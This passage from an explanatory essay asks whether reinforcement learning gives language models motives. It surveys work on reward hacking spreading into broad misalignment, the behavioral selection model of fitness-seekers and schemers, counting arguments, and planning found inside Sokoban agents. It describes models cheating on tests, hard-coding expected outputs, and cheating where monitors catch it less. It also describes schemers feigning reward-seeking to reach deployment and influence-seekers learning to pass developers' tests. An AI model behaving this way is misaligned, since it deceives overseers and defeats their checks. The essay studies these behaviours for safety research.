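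The programming problems involved nobody to blackmail or frame, so the models never earned any reward for blackmailing or framing people. This counts against saying that training favoured ruthlessness. An adaptationist could reply that training strengthened a general willingness to break rules, which earned reward because it led to cheating.

Changing a few words in the prompt produced the most informative result for this dispute. In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, presents bad behaviour as acceptable during training so that the model won't generalize from it. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

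The problems and the scoring were the same whether or not the prompt permitted cheating, so a model didn't need to become broadly misaligned to earn the reward. Some general willingness to break rules may still have helped the models trained without that permission learn to cheat. But the reward alone doesn't explain why they acquired that willingness and not just a habit of cheating on tests. Jose and Stastny presume that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. This association presumably has less influence when the prompt permits cheating.

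They also tried to remove the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

One might suspect that these models simply had more practice at cheating, since they learned it sooner. The training method makes this unlikely. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and the size of the update depends on

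*A* = *r* − *r̄*

where *r* is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average for the group (the full formula also rescales the result). If one attempt in four passes, its *A* is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and for each of the others it is −0.25. If all four pass, *A* is 0 for every attempt, and the model stops changing. Once a model cheated every time, further cheating taught it almost nothing, and its misalignment stayed level.

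Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to weaken. That may be true, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't identify the mechanism.

Other work limits what we can conclude from the success of inoculation prompting. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In their experiments, which mostly trained models on example answers instead of rewards, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own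 outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning.

A trigger can be hard to guess. After training on a dataset in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary test questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip.

### American cheese and a small weapon

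In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what happens when reinforcement learning rewards a model for breaking rules it has already learned. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-America, and prefer six cheeses more common in America to six European ones. They included the last two because they are easy to measure.

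In one experiment, the researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from giving harmful answers in 8% of cases to 82% in 60 steps. Models with the constitution reached only 60% in that time, though they had nearly caught up after 120 steps. The constitution's rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because the model learned about as slowly when the researchers left that rule out.

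Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. Since it gave harmful answers about as often, the reward evidently didn't depend on making excuses. The excuses more likely arose because the models with the constitution had retained a rule and were rewarded for breaking it.

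In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. On another set, AI monitors caught fewer of these models' cheats than of the original model's. The researchers brought in the monitors only after training, so evading them had earned no reward, and the result doesn't show that training taught the models to hide. The models with the constitution seem to have cheated on different problems, where cheating was harder to spot.

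The constitution still had some influence. On written tasks unlike the coding problems, these models gamed the stated grading method about half as often as the original model did. The preference for American cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training, but the pro-America preference often faded, even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following its constitution. Neither kind of training rewarded or penalized patriotism or taste in cheese as such, so we can't explain the difference by saying that training rewarded only one of the preferences.

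Extreme misalignment stayed close to zero in these models, including those that had learned to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues used a smaller model than Jose and Stastny, from a different family, and different coding tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered. They also trained only one model on each version of the constitution. But the results show that rewarding a model for cheating doesn't always make it broadly misaligned.

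### How to tell a selected trait from a by-product

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who distinguished selection for a trait from mere selection of it, worked with the biologist Steven Orzack on a test of adaptive explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a researcher builds two models of how a trait evolved, one that includes only selection and one that adds influences such as chance and constraints. If the selection-only model predicts the trait accurately and the additions don't improve the prediction, selection is enough to explain the trait.

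The same test works for training. If reward alone determined misalignment, all of Jose and Stastny's cheating models would be about equally misaligned, whatever the prompt, but they aren't.

Unlike most biologists, engineers can run the history again with one thing changed. To find out whether a reward for cheating produced a trait, they can train a second model on similar tasks without the loopholes. In one of Khursheed and colleagues' models, lying increased after training that rewarded cheating. It also increased after training on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on, so the reward for cheating may have had little to do with it. Without that comparison, the first result would look like dishonesty spreading from code to conversation.

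A more direct test is to suppress the trait and see whether the model gets less reward, much as geneticists disable a gene to see what it does. When Anthropic suppressed one of its models' internal representation of being graded, the model's reward fell. If the reward had stayed the same, the representation would have looked more like a by-product, although the model might also have had another way to get the same score.

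Researchers can also check the training record. If a behaviour never occurred in training, reward can't have strengthened it directly, though training may have strengthened something that causes it. If it did occur, they can check whether attempts that included it scored higher than other attempts at the same task. They should also test the model from before training to see whether it already behaved that way. On the set of impossible problems where monitors missed more of the cheating, gpt-oss-20b already cheated before Khursheed and colleagues rewarded it for cheating, and their training raised the rate only slightly.

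The answer can change during training, because a by-product can become useful. A model might first acquire a general willingness to break rules as a side effect of learning one trick, and later earn reward because that willingness helps it find other tricks. Further training would then favour the trait for its own effects. Suppressing the trait in the finished model would lower its reward, which would wrongly suggest that training had favoured the trait from the start. Researchers would have to repeat the test on earlier checkpoints to see the change.

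## Can a model's motives be predicted from what training would reward?

The tests that separate selected traits from by-products start with a finished model and work back to its training. Developers would also like to predict, before they train a powerful system, what is likely to drive its decisions. The most careful attempt to do this by reasoning about selection is the *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed in December 2025. Much of it reorganizes older ideas. Some people had predicted that advanced AI would pursue reward, others that it would pursue some arbitrary long-term goal, and others that it would have a jumble of habits and drives. Mallen and Shlegeris pointed out that the arguments for all three predictions assume that an AI with the predicted motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning strengthens.

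### Patterns that gain influence

A *cognitive pattern*, in this model, is any computation inside an AI that affects what it does. Turner's tidying robot might have one that makes it reach out whenever something like rubbish appears in the middle of its view. A pattern's *influence* is how much the AI's actions depend on it. One way to measure this is to disable the pattern and see how far the probabilities of the actions move:

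influence = Σ *q*(*a*) × ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the normal probability of action *a*, and *q*(*a*) is its probability with the pattern disabled. If the robot normally reaches for a piece of rubbish 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time with the pattern disabled, the pattern's influence is about 1.76. If disabling the pattern changes nothing, its influence is 0. In this vocabulary, training selects a pattern when the pattern gains influence.

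A motivation, or *X-seeker*, is a pattern that makes the AI more likely to take actions it expects to lead to X. X could be long-term power, or something as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that the network contains a separate part for the motive or for the expectation. Calling an AI an X-seeker therefore means only that it acts as if X were its goal, whether or not anything inside it represents X. Any behaviour can be made to fit this definition, just as a brick can be described as maximising some reward function. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as an advantage because it lets them describe rote habits and long-term plans in the same terms.

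The prediction then depends on how much a pattern's behaviour would cause it to gain influence and on *implicit priors*, a catch-all term for everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others.

### From an action to deployment

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the chain of causes is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

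*Deployment* is the period when the AI does useful work, inside or outside the company. Reward leads to influence in deployment because training uses reward to strengthen whatever produced the rewarded actions.

To judge how strongly training favours a motive to pursue X, we find X on this chain and ask whether an AI that pursued X would increase its own influence. An AI that pursues reward would, and so would one that pursues passed tests, though it would lose some influence by ignoring the reward model. X can also come at the far end of the chain. Suppose an AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible in fifty years. It can't do much about that during training, but it could later if it is still the same AI when people deploy it. If it understands this, it will earn as much reward as it can during training.

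Some goals are not on the causal chain that leads to influence. Suppose the training program copies each reward into a log file that plays no part in the updates. Passing tests raises both the logged number and the real reward, so an AI that cares only about the log will pass tests and gain influence. If it later finds a way to edit the file, doing so will raise the logged number without increasing its influence. How well this motive does in training therefore depends on what the AI is able to do.

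Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that an AI is more likely to be selected if it seeks things correlated with being selected. The correlation has to remain when the AI tries to increase the thing it seeks, and the log file doesn't meet this condition.

### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures

In this example, any of three kinds of motive could lead to the behaviour that training favours most. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. Mallen's 2026 follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research), describes several varieties.

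The familiar reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current *episode*, the set of actions that share one reward. But many training methods strengthen each action according to its *return*, which adds up the rewards that come after it:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is at most 1, with values below 1 making later rewards count for less. An AI could therefore care only about the return on the action it is taking now. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and this AI behaves like a reward-seeker. Mallen thinks this AI might be safer than a reward-seeker, since nobody could take over the world in one action, though he doesn't put much weight on this.

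An influence-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work in deployment, even if that means giving up reward. In principle, developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer the AI control over its own training inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept, even though the developers will then get rid of it, while an influence-seeker should decline. However, the AI may not believe the offer.

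Honest tests also affect which motives persist. Developers test models before release and retrain the ones they don't like, so a reward-seeker that reveals its motives loses the influence it gained in training. If developers keep removing the motives they can detect, they may end up with a trustworthy model or with an influence-seeker that has learned to pass the tests.

*Schemers* pursue something that influence in deployment would help them achieve, like the AI that wants paperclips. Any such goal counts, including a benevolent one. Schemers may be slightly less fit than the chain suggests, because they have reasons to take risks with their influence. For example, one might deliberately do bad safety research and get caught.

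The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a *kludge*. An AI might want to pass tests when it is coding and to sound agreeable when it is chatting, and have a fixed habit of closing brackets. Each motive has to match the reward only in the situations where it is active. *Select and Improve* (2026) found something similar for problem-solving strategies. In its experiments, reinforcement learning trained models to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different types of problem.

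A mixture of narrow motives does worst on unfamiliar training tasks. If none of an AI's motives suits a new task but it can work out what would score well, it will get more reward by acting on that knowledge, so training should strengthen the more general motive to score well. How often this happens depends on how varied the rewards are. If a company uses only a handful of grading methods, one narrow motive for each may be enough. The evidence so far points to something between these extremes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, found that exploits learned in one game could transfer to others, though only in "structured but limited ways".

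### Nine tests out of ten

An invented example shows what selection can and can't determine. A model has to write a function that adds up prices, and the reward is the number of tests the function passes, out of ten. Nine of the tests are correct, but the tenth passes only if the function returns 18 for 12 + 5.

| Motive | What it does about the wrong test | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants correct code** | Writes a function that adds correctly | 9 |
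| **Reward-seeker** | Adds a special case, because that earns more reward | 10 |
| **Schemer** | Adds a special case, because it wants to reach deployment | 10 |
| **Mixture of motives** | Adds a special case, because one of its motives is to see every test pass | 10 |

Training selects against the only motive the engineers intended. But the last three models submit the same program and get the same reward, so the reward can't favour any of them over the others. If the engineers correct the tenth test, all four models pass every test, and training no longer selects against the intended motive but doesn't favour it either.

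Even the pressure against the intended motive works only if the special case turns up during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that when training compares several attempts at a task, a model picks up a new action only after that action has beaten the alternatives often enough. If a model adds the special case once in 1,000 attempts, and training compares attempts in groups of eight, only about one group in 125 will contain an example. If every other attempt passes nine tests, the other groups are ties, and the model learns nothing from them. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this point. They don't expect AIs to end up with the fittest possible motives, and assuming so would be a Panglossian mistake.

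### A bird at a berry bush

Biologists make predictions of this kind with *optimality models*. They list what an animal could do, choose a quantity that selection probably favours, and calculate which option yields the most of it. Suppose a bird finds 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, and needs two minutes to fly to the next bush. Leaving after one minute gives it 10 berries every three minutes, or 3.3 a minute. Leaving after two gives 16 every four minutes, or 4 a minute, and leaving after three gives 19 every five, or 3.8. The model predicts that the bird will leave after two minutes.

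The bird doesn't have to calculate anything. It might leave when berries become hard to find, or always stay for two minutes, and the prediction for an ordinary bush would be the same. Grafen's results similarly connect selection to an imaginary maximizing agent without describing the animal's mind.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model of this sort to AI. It treats the copies of an AI agent as a lineage, and all the copies in a generation face the same conditions. Suppose that people reward one action in 80% of generations and its alternative in the other 20%, and that copies taking the unrewarded action leave no successors. A lineage in which every copy takes the usual winner will die out the first time people reward the alternative. If a share *f* of the copies take the usual winner, and the survivors always multiply by the same factor, long-run growth depends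 on

0.8 × ln *f* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.8, so we can predict that selection will favour lineages that split 80 to 20. The calculation is the same whether each copy chooses at random or responds to some irrelevant detail of its input.

A biologist can often leave out the mechanism without harm, because the aim is to predict what birds do at the sort of bush they evolved with. Mallen and Shlegeris, however, want to predict what an AI will do in deployment, where it may have options it never had in training. If a bush has berries that ripen while the bird waits, a bird that stays for two minutes will behave differently from one that leaves when berries get scarce. The same goes for the models that passed all ten tests. Mallen writes in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different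 outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

A fitness-seeker that represents its target is a special case, because what training favours, what the AI behaves as if it were pursuing and what it represents are all the same. Its human counterpart would be a man who donates to sperm banks because he wants as many descendants as possible. Such men are very rare, although selection would favour them. A schemer, by contrast, may behave in training as if it cared only about reward while representing a different goal.

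### Equal rewards, unequal starts

Since reward can't choose among these motives, something else has to. One candidate is how common each motive is when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from a research lab that works on AI safety, studies this with a policy like the one made of two numbers, except that it has more options and one version treats the options as motives. On average, an update changes an option's number by

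η × *p* × (*r* − *r̄*)

where η is the step size, *p* is the option's current probability, *r* is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward. We can apply this to the ten tests. Suppose that, to begin with, the intended motive drives 70% of attempts, a mixture 20%, reward-seeking 8% and scheming 2%. The average reward is 9.3. With a step size of 1, one update gives:

| Motive | Reward | Share before | Change to its number | Share after |
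|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants correct code** | 9 | 70% | −0.21 | 62.9% |
| **Mixture of motives** | 10 | 20% | +0.14 | 25.5% |
| **Reward-seeker** | 10 | 8% | +0.056 | 9.4% |
| **Schemer** | 10 | 2% | +0.014 | 2.2% |

The mixture started 2.5 times as common as reward-seeking and is now 2.7 times as common, although both earned the same reward. Geodesic proves that if training proceeds in very small steps, the more common of two equally rewarded options keeps increasing its lead as long as some lower-reward option remains.

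Under natural selection, two types that reproduce equally well grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same apart from chance. In Geodesic's model, by contrast, the more common of two equally rewarded options comes up more often and so gets a bigger push each time. Treating equally rewarded motives like equally fit organisms therefore gives the wrong prediction, at least for this kind of policy.

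A motive that is stronger at the start of training can still lose to one that earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the hack is rare enough at first, the policy learns to do the task honestly, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. Geodesic warns that its examples don't prove that large language models behave the same way, but there is some evidence that they can. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in settings where two policies earned equal reward. Which policy grew stronger depended largely on traits they had given the model beforehand.

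*Physics of RL*, another mathematical post, examines the effect of varied training environments. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can outcompete task-specific skills if it works better from the start or improves faster. With many environments, it has a further advantage if practice at guessing what one grader rewards also helps with other graders. In the post's simulations, even when reasoning about reward was very rare at first, it came to dominate once there were enough different environments. The rarer it was at first, the more environments this took.

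The post assumes that getting better at a task's own skills doesn't help attempts that reason about reward, and acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic. One commenter added that if reasoning about reward is only useful on top of ordinary skill, a model may do better by just improving the skill. The prediction that training on a variety of environments encourages reward-seeking fits the growing grader gap that OpenAI reported for o3, but nobody varied the number of environments to test whether variety was the cause.

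### Counting schemers

Other arguments about the priors favour different motives. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits are quicker to use, which favours mixtures. A schemer has to work out that earning reward will serve its real goal, and in training that extra step never changes what it does. The step might therefore disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants reward.

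The usual argument for expecting schemers is that an AI could scheme for paperclips, staples or any of countless other long-term goals, but there is only one way to want to follow the developers' instructions. Joe Carlsmith examined this *counting argument* at length in a report on scheming. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), arguing that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general.

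Suppose a network has learned the right answers to some yes-or-no questions and now faces ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the new questions, all consistent with what it has learned, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, we would expect about five correct answers. Trained networks usually do much better, so training evidently makes some ways of answering more likely than others.

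This refutes any argument that just counts goals. But a schemer would also answer new questions correctly if they resembled training questions, so the good record of neural networks on such questions isn't evidence against schemers. The chance of getting a schemer depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. If there are 1,000 possible scheming goals and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is one in 1,000. An honest motive with a chance of one in 100 would be ten times as likely. Defenders of counting arguments have replied that we should count the algorithms a network might implement, which is closer to what training searches through. To do that, though, they need facts about which algorithms gradient descent tends to find, and their conclusion would depend mostly on those facts.

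### Motives that change after training

Mallen thinks the model's most important gap is that it neglects reflection. An AI that thinks about its own goals may revise them, and he concedes that such reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers in particular may revise their goals, because ideas like reward may stop making sense to an AI that controls the reward process itself.

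One reader asked what happens if AIs keep learning in deployment, since the model treats selection as ending when deployment begins. The reply proposed looking at influence at a particular time and including everything that affects it up to then. That fixes the definition but makes the chain of causes much longer. For example, an AI might leave notes that later copies read, and a motive could spread because it leads to persuasive notes, regardless of how much training rewarded it.

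Mallen compares this to human culture, which he thinks accounts for much of what people want. *The Generalized Price Equation* describes a similarly named theory in psychology, *behavioral selection theory*, which treats evolution, culture and learning as selection processes that act on behaviour at the same time. An extended version of Mallen and Shlegeris's model could do the same for AI. That would require an account of which notes get copied and why, and there is very little evidence about that so far.

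### Training by description

Another objection is that companies do much of their alignment training with text describing how the model should behave. Anthropic trains its models on documents about themselves and on examples they generate in character, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. A commenter who thinks this is the most promising approach available doubted that a framework about reward applies to it. Mallen replied that much alignment training does use reinforcement learning, and that the framework also covers other methods because they too strengthen some patterns and weaken others.

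The reply is fair, but if every effect of training counts as either selection or a prior, no result could contradict the model, and its predictions are only as good as what we know about the priors. Experiments can measure some of these priors. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI affects how well a language model behaves, and that later training weakens these effects but doesn't remove them. The values of affordability and patriotism that Llama 3.1 8B acquired along with its cheese preferences also came from documents.

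A company could combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose it has trained a model on documents that describe an honest assistant and is about to start reinforcement learning. It can use the chain of causes to find tasks where honesty will reduce the model's reward, such as the one with the wrong tenth test, and correct them. Where honesty doesn't reduce reward, the company can only find out whether the honesty lasts by testing the model as training goes on.

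## When is it right to say that a trained model wants something?

A model doesn't necessarily want whatever training rewarded, but it may still want something. To settle whether it does, we need to know what would make that true. A language model might, for example, be honest and considerate in conversation but cheat on coding tasks. When it can't find a real solution, it writes the expected test results into its program. People who chat with it say it wants to help, and someone who reads its code might say it wants to pass tests. Who is right depends partly on facts about the model and partly on what we mean by wanting.

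### Four concepts of agent

Something that wants things is presumably an agent of some kind, and Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent.

The *minimal* concept requires only that a thing does something, as opposed to having something done to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever meets this requirement because the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat. It would not if a scientist moved the paw. Hearts qualify because they beat, and a language model qualifies because computation inside it produces its text.

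In the sense used in AI textbooks, an *intelligent* agent senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats and nearly all organisms do this, and so does a language model, since it answers different prompts differently. More sophisticated intelligent agents learn, plan or pursue goals, though they can pursue a goal without mentally representing it.

A *rational* agent, in the economist's sense, makes choices consistent enough to be described as maximizing some quantity. To be rational in this sense, the coding model would have to rank its options the same way however we worded or ordered them. Its preferences also couldn't run in a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Whether choices count as consistent also depends on how we describe the options. The small Qwen model that chose a harmful action only when it was option A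 consistently ranks A above B, even though it has no consistent ranking of harm and honest work.

Finally, an *intentional* agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by wanting something. To qualify, a language model would need states that play these roles, and philosophers disagree about what that takes.

### One purpose or several

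Okasha thinks we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. Some plants lack this unity. Their mitochondria have their own genes, and some of these genes spread by making the plant male-sterile. Male sterility makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not as a goal of the plant.

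Wilson objects that if a single trait of this sort destroyed unity, hardly any organism would be unified. Okasha doesn't intend the condition so strictly. But once we allow some disunity, we could equally say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria and remains an agent. People have conflicting purposes too, and we still say what they want, except in extreme cases. Wilson concludes that unity comes in degrees, which makes it much less clear when the condition rules out treating something as an agent.

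Okasha's condition concerns why traits evolved, so its counterpart for the coding model concerns why training strengthened the model's habits. Perhaps cheating passed tests, and consideration pleased a reward model. Both habits raised the reward, much as an animal's traits raise its fitness, so treating the model as if it were after reward may help to explain where they came from. That doesn't tell us whether one motive or several drive the model now. At least three accounts fit what we have seen, and they differ in new situations:

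| What drives the model | Coding, when the user asks it to report failure instead of cheating | Conversation, when it learns that its grader rewards flattery the user doesn't want |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasing its grader** | Does whatever it thinks the grader will reward | Flatters |
| **Separate habits for coding and conversation** | Cheats anyway | Doesn't flatter |
| **Helping the user, which it had taken to include passing the tests** | Reports failure | Doesn't flatter |

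A model with separate habits has the least unity. If unity comes in degrees, we might still say that it wants tests to pass, but only when it is coding.

In mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that it quite made sense to speak of a model's preferences. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, they guess that something like "a giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drives language models. They also suggest that a model may be playing a character, and that a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, makes it play a different one. Its apparent preferences would then change, but its underlying drive to play characters would not. So a model that behaves inconsistently could still have a single drive behind its behaviour, though nobody would guess that drive from either character alone.

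### What best explains the behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of prediction. We assume a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can usually guess a chess program's next move more easily by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by tracing its calculations.

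According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its complex behaviour, whatever is inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to cases where a language model uses a new name to refer to something. An interpretationist can treat such cases as evidence that the model has desires, because the view requires only patterns in the model's overall behaviour.

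On this view, we attribute beliefs and desires together. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Suppose the coding model writes the number 42 into its program. We can say that it wants the test to pass if we also say that it believes the test expects 42. We could also say that it wants to annoy its user and believes that the number will be annoying. Both pairs fit this action, so we need to see more of the model's behaviour to rule one out.

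Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that a coding agent wants things, since it seems to have beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to satisfy the user's request, and a plan that it revises when something fails. But the goal comes from the user's prompt, and many agents start each session without memories of the last. Pretraining, later training and instructions all influence the agent, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork.

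Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem for the claim that a model wants something, since a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent. A session that is playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, even if another session of the same model is writing a sonnet. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. They leave the question open.

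An interpretationist who accepts the first reply can say that our imaginary model wants to pass tests in one session and to help in another. But then we can infer little about the next session from what the model wants in this one.

### A state that causes the choice

*Representationalism*, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that wanting something requires an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. The coding model wants the tests to pass only if some state inside it represents their passing as something to bring about and helps cause the cheating. Representing the tests isn't enough, because a model that wanted to report its failures honestly would have to represent the tests too.

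Researchers could look for such a state and suppress it. If the model then reported being stuck in cases where it would have cheated, and could still program as well as before, a representationalist would have good evidence that the state was a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will be able to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. However, a state that guides the model under one wording but not another may not count as a desire.

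Suppose instead that researchers find no such state, only hundreds of small habits, each suited to a different kind of test, which together make the model very good at getting tests to pass. An interpretationist could say that the model wants the tests to pass, while a representationalist would say that it only behaves as if it did. They could agree on every fact about the mechanism and still disagree about whether to call this wanting, so it is more useful to report which kind of goal the evidence supports than to say only that the model wants something.

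### Goals that come from a history of learning

Neither position treats training as part of what wanting is. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that having a goal does depend on a particular kind of history, and this is the best argument for linking training to wanting.

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of agency. A bird sees red pellets, pecks at them and finds them tasty. Learning connects a state of its visual system to pecking, partly because that state correlates with red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird now acts on a thought about pellets. Butlin objects that an image classifier also meets these conditions, because training connects a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas to the label "panda". The classifier has a function, as a heart does, but it isn't pursuing anything.

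In Butlin's view, the classifier lacks a history of learning that was sensitive to *instrumental value*, the way an output helps by making later rewards available. *Q-learning*, a kind of reinforcement learning, has this sensitivity. It keeps an estimate Q of the future reward that follows each action, and corrects it using the error

*R* + γ × Q(next action) − Q(this action)

where *R* is the immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. Suppose a robot can press a button that earns 1, or open a door that earns nothing but leads to a room where another action earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. When the robot first earns the 10, its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The button can never be worth more than 1, so the robot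 now prefers the door.

Suppose a model prefers to open a certain door because, during training, opening it led to later reward. Butlin says that a history like this gives the whole system a goal, while functions can belong to its parts. The system keeps the goal if engineers stop training it, because its behavior still results from that history.

Under this theory, a second robot trained on examples of the first one's choices would have no goal, even if it behaved identically, because its training did not depend on where its actions led. The policy made of two numbers has no goal either, because its choices never affect the situation it faces next. The same is true of a language model that has only been pretrained, since its guesses never changed the text it saw afterwards. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning over many steps would seem to have a goal, because everything it writes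 becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

If Butlin is right, "reinforcement learning gave this agent a goal" can be literally true, and the goal is greater reward. But he uses "goal" to mean a standard of success, and says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In this sense, our model's cheating succeeds whenever it earns reward, even if nothing in the model represents reward. So Butlin's theory is compatible with Turner's point that reward need not be what a trained model is trying to get.

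The copied robot also shows why this sense of "goal" won't answer a developer's main question. Anyone worried about what the first robot will do next should be just as worried about the second. And if the training reward fitted both finding doors and finding red things, we can't tell from a history of pursuing reward which the agent will look for in a new maze.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it, and they have had the most success with networks that play games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

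Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that nobody had programmed to plan. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether the agent would push a box off each square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Some of the decoded plans began with an obvious route and switched to a longer one when the first was blocked. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

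They then edited the plans in 200 levels where the agent could walk a short route or a long one. They added activity that stood for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and activity to steer the agent towards the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size did so in only 28% to 34%. Edits to a box's route were less reliable, succeeding in 56% to 81% of cases, but still worked much better than random ones.

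*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same type of network, found plans that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more computing time before it had to commit to a course of action.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network builds a plan. The network stores grids of numbers, called channels, in which a high number on a square represents pushing a box from there in a particular direction. It starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them towards each other. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can replace it. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.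 Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Wiping 37 of these channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%, while wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are now agentic mesa-optimizers, which are trained agents that search using an objective of their own. They take the objective to be the numbers on the paths, which work somewhat like estimates of how good each push is. The match is loose, because the mechanism that chooses between paths has built-in biases, such as one that favours down over right in a tie.

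The path values also leave out route length, which affected the reward in training. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a route with four extra steps earned 0.4 less. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Training favoured short routes and the agent behaves as if it preferred them, but the plan it acts on contains no such preference.

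All this evidence comes from small networks, and most of it comes from one game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues say the same about whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

### The checkmate that the network didn't play

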